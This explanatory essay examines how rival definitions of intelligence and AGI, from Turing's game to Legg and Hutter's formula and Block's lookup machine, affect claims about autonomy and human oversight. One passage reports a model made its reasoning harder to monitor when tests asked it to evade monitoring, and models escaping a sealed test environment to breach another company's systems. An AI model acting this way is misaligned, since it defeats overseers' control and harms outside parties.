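# How definitions of intelligence shape claims about general AI and the need for human oversight

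## What a definition of intelligence decides

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do a wide range of tasks at about human level or above. Researchers agree on little beyond that. They differ over which tasks count and how well a system must do them, and some hold that the speed of learning is more important than the tasks. The disagreement matters in practice because people often use the claim that a system is generally intelligent to draw conclusions about what it will do by itself and how closely anyone needs to watch it.

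A dispute in September 2026 over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived illustrates most of the difficulty of defining it. On 3 September, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a press account in which Brockman was asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

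Neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI or named a test that a system must pass to qualify. Brockman cited Astra's skill at operating a computer and its score on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), but didn't claim that either settled the question. In OpenAI's own launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the letters AGI appear only in the names of benchmarks. Huang had made the same declaration in March, citing the popularity of AI agents, and in August had told investors that the milestone was senseless. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) inferred a commercial motive. Such a motive would not make his claim false, but a loosely defined term makes it easier for a seller to say the milestone has been reached.

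*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports objections from two Australian specialists, on quite different grounds. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales would be "amazed" if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh therefore thinks Brockman is probably wrong, but that judgement relies on a standard Brockman never accepted, matching people across the board. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition is stable enough to support a judgement at all, which would mean that Brockman's claim can't yet be right or wrong.

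### Capability, autonomy and oversight

Someone who hears that AGI has arrived is likely to infer claims about capability, autonomy and oversight all at once. A capability claim is about what a system can do under stated conditions. For instance, OpenAI said that Astra can lay out a printed circuit board in a design program and fill out a draft tax return from a wage statement. An autonomy claim is that a system can or will pursue goals over time without human direction. An oversight claim is about whether and how humans should supervise the system.

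Capability and autonomy can vary independently. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees for years with nobody directing it, but it can do almost nothing else. A model that proves hard theorems, but only when someone types in a question, has great capability and, in that setting, hardly any autonomy. Capability alone doesn't determine how much supervision a system needs, which also depends on how much damage an error would do and whether a supervisor would notice it in time.

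OpenAI has defined AGI in two ways, only one of which requires autonomy. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase that *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) sets beside Brockman's remarks. A system that beat every professional but waited for instructions at each step would not meet this definition. It could still meet OpenAI's other definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Whether "AGI has arrived" implies anything about autonomy therefore depends on which definition the speaker has in mind.

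The oversight questions at the launch did not depend on settling the debate about AGI. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. Fried recalled that in July, OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed-off test environment and breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Someone who considers the AGI debate empty could still want tighter controls after that.

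In arguments about supervision, a system has a human in the loop if a person must approve its decisions before they take effect. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The difference matters when the person does nothing, perhaps because they are tired or looking at another screen, since a decision then takes effect unless it needed their approval.

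Real products combine these arrangements. When OpenAI's safety checks pause an Astra task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the model continues, which puts a person in the loop for that action. OpenAI also uses software to do the monitoring, running classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop what looks unauthorized. Mia Glaese, a research vice president at OpenAI, expected customers to delegate more complex work "with humans directing the work at a much higher level", as Franzen reported. That sounds closer to a human on the loop, but it is a forecast about how people will choose to work, which a capability score can't establish.

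### Kinds of definition

People who ask for "the definition" of intelligence may want different things. A dictionary entry describes how speakers ordinarily use a word, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. A stipulation sets out how someone intends to use a word from now on, so it can't be false, but it can be a bad choice. The definition in OpenAI's charter is a stipulation, and Johnson's complaint in Information Age is the right kind of criticism to make of it. Johnson objects that "economically valuable" carries a value judgement that depends on wages, regulation and what societies reward, and that it leaves out care and ethical judgement. These objections raise the question of why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence.

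An operational definition fixes a concept by the procedure used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he held that a concept means nothing more than the corresponding set of operations. Length, for example, is what one gets by laying a measuring rod along an object. Astronomers can't lay rods out to a star, so they use light instead, and Bridgman concluded that their "length" is strictly a different concept and ought to have a different name.

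In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence operationally, as what intelligence tests measure. A strict operational definition lets anyone check a claim by running the test, but it leaves no way to ask whether the test is any good. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure, and under such a definition every test has it automatically. Two benchmarks that ranked the same systems differently would not contradict each other, because each would define a different thing.

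Few people who argue about AI benchmarks will, when pressed, treat a test as the definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that Brockman had cited and on which Astra scored close to the maximum. After testing Astra, the foundation said that it saw meaningful progress but was "not claiming that it is AGI".

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a further option in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), under the name explication. One starts from a vague everyday concept and proposes a sharper one to do its work. Carnap's example was the fish. Everyday speakers once counted whales as fish, and zoologists put a narrower concept in place of the old one, because the animals that remain have far more in common and support more general statements. Carnap judged such replacements by four criteria:

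- **Similarity.** The new concept should apply in most of the cases where people used the old one, though it may depart from ordinary usage in places, as with the whales.
- **Exactness.** Explicit rules should govern its use and connect it with other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should allow many general statements, whether empirical laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity.** It should be as simple as the other three criteria permit.

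Carnap held that an explication is never true or false, only more or less satisfactory. This seems the most useful way to treat rival definitions of intelligence, because it lets critics argue about more than whose usage is correct. The criteria for a satisfactory explication can conflict, though. A perfectly exact formula may differ greatly from anything people meant by "intelligent", while a definition close to ordinary speech may be too vague to settle any case.

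### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing made the first well-known operational proposal for defining machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, so he replaced it with a game. In the original party game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the version most people now know, the judge has to tell a machine from a human.

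Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. His prediction included a procedure, a time limit and a threshold, and neither announcement of September 2026 included all three.

By Carnap's criteria, Turing's game does well on exactness and simplicity but less well on similarity. A machine can be identified because it does arithmetic too fast, and Turing noted that a machine programmed to play well would make deliberate mistakes, so the game rewards hiding an ability. He also conceded that a machine might do something that should be called thinking and still play badly. The game is therefore not quite a definition, since passing was meant to be enough to show intelligence but failing proved little.

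Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025 and that the achievement barely made the news. The article attributes this to changing standards and cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the existing definition. A kinder explanation is that people had expected fluent conversation to come with other abilities and learned that it doesn't have to. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but they are hard to tell apart afterward unless someone wrote down before the test what a pass would show.

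### Where the term AGI came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could replace a person in practically any industrial or military operation. The phrase caught on only in the 2000s, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Pei Wang independently took it up as the name for a research programme. They wanted to distinguish general-purpose thinking machines from the narrow systems, such as chess programs, that most of the field was then building. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the phrase to the mid-20th century, which is closer to when the ambition arose.

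According to Science News, AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person could, including making a cup of coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged behind, researchers narrowed the definition to tasks a person could do at a computer, and later to most of the economically valuable ones.

The level of performance people expect of AGI has risen. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who observes that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Musser treats breadth of ability as separate from level of performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, were general from the start, even though the first ones were barely articulate.

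People who define intelligence differently reach different conclusions about the same technology. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI came with language models, because the set of things one can ask them to do is open-ended. He had argued in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet. Bach could accept everything Agüera y Arcas says about breadth and still not call these models intelligent, since Bach is asking how much a system has to read to do what it does.

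### Seventy definitions and a quarrel that may not end

The most cited survey of the field is *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007). It lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers. They include Boring's, Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems" and Herbert Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity".

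Legg and Hutter concede that no definition is objectively correct, but think some are more concise, precise and general than others, a view close to Carnap's. They also find more agreement than one might expect among so many definitions. In the features they extract, intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, relates to success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They use these features to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

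Some definitions of intelligence are hard to merge into one. V. A. C. Henmon counted "knowledge possessed" as part of intelligence, while Pei Wang defined it as adapting with *insufficient* knowledge and resources. An enormous store of facts therefore counts toward a system's intelligence under Henmon's definition but not under Wang's, which depends on how the system copes where the facts run out. For Roger Schank, intelligence means "getting better over time", so a system that performs superbly but never improves would lack it. Legg and Hutter reply that learning is implicit in their definition, because an agent needs it to succeed in many environments. That holds if the environments are unfamiliar enough, but an agent that already knows what it will meet can succeed without learning.

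The dispute over how to define intelligence may never be settled. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that endless dispute over proper use is part of how some concepts work, including art and democracy. People use such a concept to express approval of an achievement that has several parts, which they can rank differently. The standards for the achievement stay open to revision as circumstances change, and each side knows that others contest its usage.

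Much of this fits intelligence. Calling someone intelligent is normally praise. Anne Anastasi's definition, in Legg and Hutter's collection, describes a composite of the abilities needed for survival and advancement "within a particular culture", so people can rank those abilities differently. Hofstadter's moving borders look like the openness Gallie had in mind.

But Gallie also required that the rival parties look back to a shared exemplar whose authority they all accept. The human mind is the natural candidate, but not everyone accepts it. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and Legg and Hutter wanted a definition for arbitrary systems. Ambiguity could also explain a good part of the dispute. If Agüera y Arcas and Bach agreed to say "AGI by breadth" and "AGI by learning", they might find that they disagree little about what language models do. Researchers can measure how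 many kinds of task a system handles and how much data it needs, whichever definition of AGI they use. The contest in Gallie's sense seems to be over the label, which brings prestige and investment, and it could easily go on for as long as the label is worth having.

Most current arguments about general AI rely on one of four definitions. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines it as efficiency in learning new skills. Other researchers compare a system with the full range of human mental abilities, and OpenAI's charter defines general AI by its performance at economically valuable work.

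## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any system, so they turned their phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments into an equation that gives every possible agent a single number. They published it first in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and then at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

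The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

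### The formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
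- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment because they didn't want a different score for every way of weighting later rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second 36, but by turn 1,000 the second is ahead. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. With the cap, each environment offers a limited amount of reward, and the timing of that reward is part of the environment.

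The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, halving an environment's contribution for each extra bit of program length. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong. An agent in an unfamiliar environment also has to choose among explanations that fit what it has observed, so the measure should, on average, reward agents that choose simple ones.

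An environment that is complex in this sense can still be easy. If its rules are very intricate but it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, a system that does nothing will get the maximum reward.

No program can compute K for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those never stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. The length of any known program for an environment is an upper bound on K, but a shorter program may exist.

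Legg and Hutter accept this. Unlike Boring, who let the test define the concept, they argue that the definition should be as strong as possible and that tests should approximate it as well as they can. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence has none. If they had defined randomness by a fixed set of tests, someone could have built a patterned sequence that passed them all.

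### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns the full reward in A and little elsewhere, while a generalist earns 0.6 everywhere.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight | Weight after swapping A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
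| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The specialist scores 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.575. The generalist scores 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525, so the specialist counts as more intelligent, which is odd for a measure that is supposed to capture breadth. Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which they rank below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. But Deep Blue ranks low partly because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and so has little weight, and a specialist in something simple enough can score well.

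An environment's complexity, K, depends on the language its program is written in, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Chess, for example, would be a very short program in a language with a built-in command for it. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other by using a translator of fixed length, so changing the language changes K by at most a constant. That constant is harmless in much of the theory of complexity, but in this formula each bit of difference in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of two.

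Suppose another reference machine gives A a complexity of 3 and C a complexity of 1. The specialist now scores 0.125 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.275 and the generalist still scores 0.525, so the ranking has reversed even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this weakness but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can be severe. They studied AIXI, the theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. These weights, called its "universal prior", need not match the weights used to score it.

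Leike and Hutter built what they call a dogmatic prior. They pick any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They then give a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Since it never departs, it never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards. If the policy is bad enough, this version of AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the bottom of the original scale.

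The scale can go wrong in the same way. Suppose nearly all the weight goes to an environment where an ordinary AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. AIXI then scores close to 0, and an agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores near the top under some choice of weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

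The practical lesson is a little weaker than that. The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard them as unnatural, but nobody has a good account of what a natural machine would be. One could require short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Smaller reversals don't need such contrived machines, as the two-bit swap above shows. Anyone reporting a Legg–Hutter score should therefore specify the reference machine, just as they would specify a frame of reference for a speed.

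### Attempts at a usable test

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo built a test on related ideas in the late 1990s. His C-Test asks people or programs to complete letter sequences of known complexity. An easy one is a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. A harder one, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, interleaves two sequences, and the next letter is g. Because K can't be computed, he used a substitute devised by Leonid Levin that counts a program's running time as well as its length. The substitute can be computed because a search can give up on programs that take too long. Legg and Hutter praised the C-Test but objected that the test-taker only watches and predicts, whereas success in the real world requires one to be "more than an insightful spectator".

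Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to meet that objection in *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010). Their test puts the agent in interactive environments, again with a computable measure of complexity. They exclude environments in which the agent can't recover from one early mistake, and they balance the rewards so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. The test gets harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly. The examiner can stop at any time and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

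Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including both inventors, tried a simplified version of the test on people in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011). Q-learning, an elementary reinforcement learning algorithm, did about as well as the people on the same exercises. This could be a failure of construct validity, since hardly anyone thinks Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. But Legg and Hutter had wondered in 2007 whether humans would score very high, since their brains are largely set up to process input from human senses. If they don't, the measure may be working as designed but measuring something other than what most people call intelligence. I don't think a prototype can settle which explanation is right, but either one is a problem for anyone who wants to use the score to decide when machines have caught up with us.

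Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a variant in two 2008 essays, *Measuring Optimization Power* and *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. He ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then calculates what fraction are at least as good as the one it brought about. If that fraction is 1 in 1,024, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization power, because 1,024 is 2 to the power 10. He then divides by the resources used, so an agent that reaches the same outcome with a tenth of the computing time is ten times as intelligent by this measure. He also requires the ability to carry over between different domains.

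Legg and Hutter reject the division. They say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of precomputed answers. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about the rat but less so about the table, where most people would say the intelligence lay in whoever worked out the answers. Yudkowsky's version handles the table better, but it leaves other choices open. The ranking of two systems can depend on whether one measures time, energy or memory, and the number of bits depends on how one counts the possible outcomes, which is another form of the reference machine problem.

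### Whether any intelligence is general

Some critics think the whole project is impossible. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that all search algorithms do equally well on average when every possible problem is given equal weight. For example, if every string of 0s and 1s is equally likely, any rule for predicting the next digit is right half the time, even one that always bets against the pattern so far.

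Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their formula doesn't have. Their measure gives simple patterns more weight, so an agent that bets on simple patterns can beat one that bets against them. This answers the theorem, but it also means that general intelligence is possible because of the weights, and Leike and Hutter showed how much depends on them.

The dispute became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, denied that general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis argued that a brain, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough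 time, memory and data.

LeCun and three co-authors replied at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, whom they consider good at chess only relative to other humans because he is bad at it by the standard of ordinary software.

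Hassabis and LeCun are both right, but Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun about what it can do with the resources it has. Hassabis's sense of "general" is too easy to satisfy to be of much use, since a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would also qualify. LeCun's sliver is also a weaker objection than it sounds, because an agent limited to it misses very little that anyone would want to know. For example, 30 yes-or-no features can describe about a billion different objects, and for almost every possible way of sorting those objects into two classes, the only way to get it right is to memorise about a billion answers.

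Goldfeder and colleagues also judge Legg and Hutter's definition "Not Feasible". They say that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks ends up with almost none for each. But the formula doesn't require an even spread. In the worked example, three environments carry seven-eighths of the largest total weight possible, so an agent could ignore all the others and lose little of its score. Leike and Hutter prove that some computable agent comes arbitrarily close to the top score by storing AIXI's first moves in a table. Nobody knows how to fill in that table, so the objection has some force as engineering advice. It doesn't show that the definition is incoherent, because a scale can be useful even if no agent reaches the top.

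Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can adapt to beat humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, which is close to Chollet's measure. They recommend specialists, arguing that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry will be worse at proteins than a protein specialist, unless it develops specialised parts inside. That exception weakens their argument considerably, because many people would call a single system with specialised parts general. They also leave "useful" undefined, so someone still has to choose the tasks on which to time the learner, which was the original problem.

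Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes that choice explicit. In his framework, the claim "This system is an AGI" is incomplete until one specifies a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. He proves that the verdict can change with the probabilities by taking one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, then putting all the probability first on one and then on the other. This shows that the dependence exists, but not that it is large for any mix of tasks that people care about.

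Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as general, but his theorem requires a shift larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks, a system that fails on 1 per cent would still qualify after 2 per cent of the probability moved onto tasks it can't do. So a claim of generality depends on the mix of tasks, but it can still hold when that mix changes slightly. Legg and Hutter's formula uses one particular mix, in which simpler tasks get higher probability.

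### The agent and its goal

A high score under this definition can't support a claim about autonomy, because the definition only covers systems that already take actions and receive rewards. To score a language model that only answers questions, a researcher would first have to connect it to an environment and let it act repeatedly. The score would then describe the model in that setup, but it wouldn't show whether anyone will run the model that way.

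The goal also comes from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter put the reward in the environment because an agent in charge of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the score meaningless. They concede that a separate goal system between the agent and the environment would be more accurate. In either case, a high score shows that the agent is good at pursuing whatever is rewarded, across many different reward signals. It doesn't show what the agent would pursue if nobody supplied a reward signal, so arguments that such machines would be dangerous need a further premise about what they would pursue.

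The score also doesn't depend on whether the goal is a good one. Two environments with programs of equal length count equally, even if one rewards curing a disease and the other rewards spreading it. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is exactly as hard as scoring very high, since replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns a reward minimiser into a maximiser. Majumdar adds a separate requirement that the system seldom break given constraints, such as those on safety. Legg and Hutter's formula has no such requirement, so a constraint affects the score only if someone has written it into the rewards.

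## Encoded knowledge and an uncertain world

Legg and Hutter would give an agent the same score whether it worked out its answers or looked them up in an enormous table. The philosopher Ned Block had already argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine working from such a table would have no intelligence. This disagreement matters for human oversight because one common argument for oversight assumes that AI systems only give back their encoded knowledge, which is whatever a system holds before it starts a task, whether its makers wrote it in or it learned it in training.

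### A machine that looks up every answer

Block argued against the view that intelligence consists in what a system does or could do, whatever goes on inside it. He first improved the best-known version of that view, Turing's imitation game, because human judges are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Under Block's revised definition, which needs no judge, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Because the definition requires only the capacity, it includes people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid.

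He then described a machine that meets this definition. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose a very large team lists every one in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It always replies sensibly, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies comes from the programmers, who thought of every reply before the conversation began.

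Block argues that this machine behaves sensibly without being intelligent, so intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He compares the machine with a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who found out would stop giving Jones credit for the games. But Block thinks a machine's intelligence would be its own if its makers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, just as a child's intelligence is its own however much the parents contributed.

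An obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, though he admits he made up the figure. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made this objection in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He estimated the longest conversation a physically possible table could handle and found it too short for anything worth calling a Turing test.

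Block answers that the behavioural definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it. Anyone who amends the definition to require that a system reply sensibly without an explosion in the amount of searching concedes Block's point, because that condition is about what happens inside the system.

Block seems right about the definition, but Shieber's point is more useful to anyone testing a real system. Since no table of the required size can exist, a machine that talks sensibly for an hour on any topic must be doing something besides looking up whole conversations. Its behaviour is good evidence of some kind of processing, even though behaviour doesn't define intelligence. The evidence is much weaker when the likely questions are few enough to store, as with an exam whose questions have leaked.

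John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) makes a more sweeping argument about understanding, known as the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for responding to Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, so well that people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers. Searle held that the person doesn't understand Chinese, and that no computer could understand it merely by running a program. Critics reply that the person and the rulebook together might understand what the person alone does not. The answers are equally good whoever is right, so the argument can't establish what a system is able to do.

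### Why written-in knowledge proved brittle

For several decades, many AI researchers tried to give machines knowledge by writing it down as logical statements. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified a difficulty with this approach in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), which they named the frame problem. They were trying to prove that a person could look up a telephone number and then make a call. To complete the proof, they had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because such facts don't follow from logic alone. With 50 possible actions and 200 facts that might change, a programmer could need 10,000 statements, nearly all about things that stay the same.

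Logicians later found compact ways to write this down. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that, in many cases, one statement per fact is enough if it lists everything that can change that fact. His method works when the programmer knows the complete list.

McCarthy's qualification problem is that no list of a rule's conditions seems to be complete. His example, in *Circumscription* (1980), is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to use, and anybody can still think of another. McCarthy's remedy was to let a program assume, much as people seem to, that nothing unusual is in the way unless it has information otherwise. The assumption makes the rule usable, but the program will be wrong whenever there is an obstacle it has no information about.

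The largest attempt to write knowledge in by hand was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its staff spent more than a thousand person-years entering common sense that encyclopedias leave out because every reader has it. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville retell a well-known failure in their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016). Cyc processed a story about a man named Fred shaving in the morning. It had a rule that people have no electrical parts. Because Fred was holding an electric razor, Cyc treated "FredWhileShaving" as having electrical parts and generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. A programmer can fix this by adding another rule, but only after someone notices that it is missing.

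Language models avoid much of this trouble because nobody writes their rules. They learn regularities from enormous amounts of text, including many that no Cyc engineer would have thought to enter. But what they learn can still be outdated, and they can still be used in situations unlike anything in their training.

### Listed and unlisted possibilities

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight divided incomplete knowledge into risk, where one can put a reliable probability on each outcome, and uncertainty, where one can't. Champagne makers know roughly what proportion of their bottles will burst, so they treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. A person deciding whether to start a new kind of business has no similar past cases from which to estimate the chance of success.

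The statistician Leonard Savage made a related distinction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his example, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two possible states of the egg and three possible acts give six outcomes to compare. Savage called a simplified situation like this a small world. Given a probability for each state and a value for each outcome, the cook can use his theory to choose. But he thought it "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic by listing every possibility in advance.

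In a large world, some possibilities aren't on anyone's list. The cook who has estimated the probability that the sixth egg is rotten may discover that a guest is allergic to eggs, and a more accurate estimate would not help with that.

AIXI, the top-scoring agent under Legg and Hutter's formula, avoids this problem by having every computable environment on its list, but no computer could carry out the calculation. By contrast, Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. "Insufficient" means that the system has limited computing power, that new tasks can arrive at any moment with deadlines, and that those tasks can be about anything.

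Wang's definition excludes AIXI, which has unlimited resources, and Block's machine, which has a complete list and never adapts. It also excludes an ordinary sorting program, which already has a correct procedure and enough time to run it. A language model is harder to classify because its makers usually stop changing its weights (internal settings) when they release it, but it can still adjust to what a user types, and other software can save notes for it to read later.

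Wang's definition is a poor guide to how much supervision a system needs. A newborn baby meets it despite being bad at most things, and a system with vast fixed knowledge can be extremely useful or dangerous without meeting it. The definition does imply that anything intelligent, including a person, will sometimes be wrong, because it will have to act before it knows enough.

### From incomplete knowledge to human involvement

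Many people feel that the trouble with rules and lists is a reason to keep humans involved in what AI systems do. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems run on encoded knowledge.
2. Encoded knowledge is always incomplete.
3. Cases that nobody foresaw call for judgement.
4. Only humans can supply that judgement.
5. So humans must stay involved.

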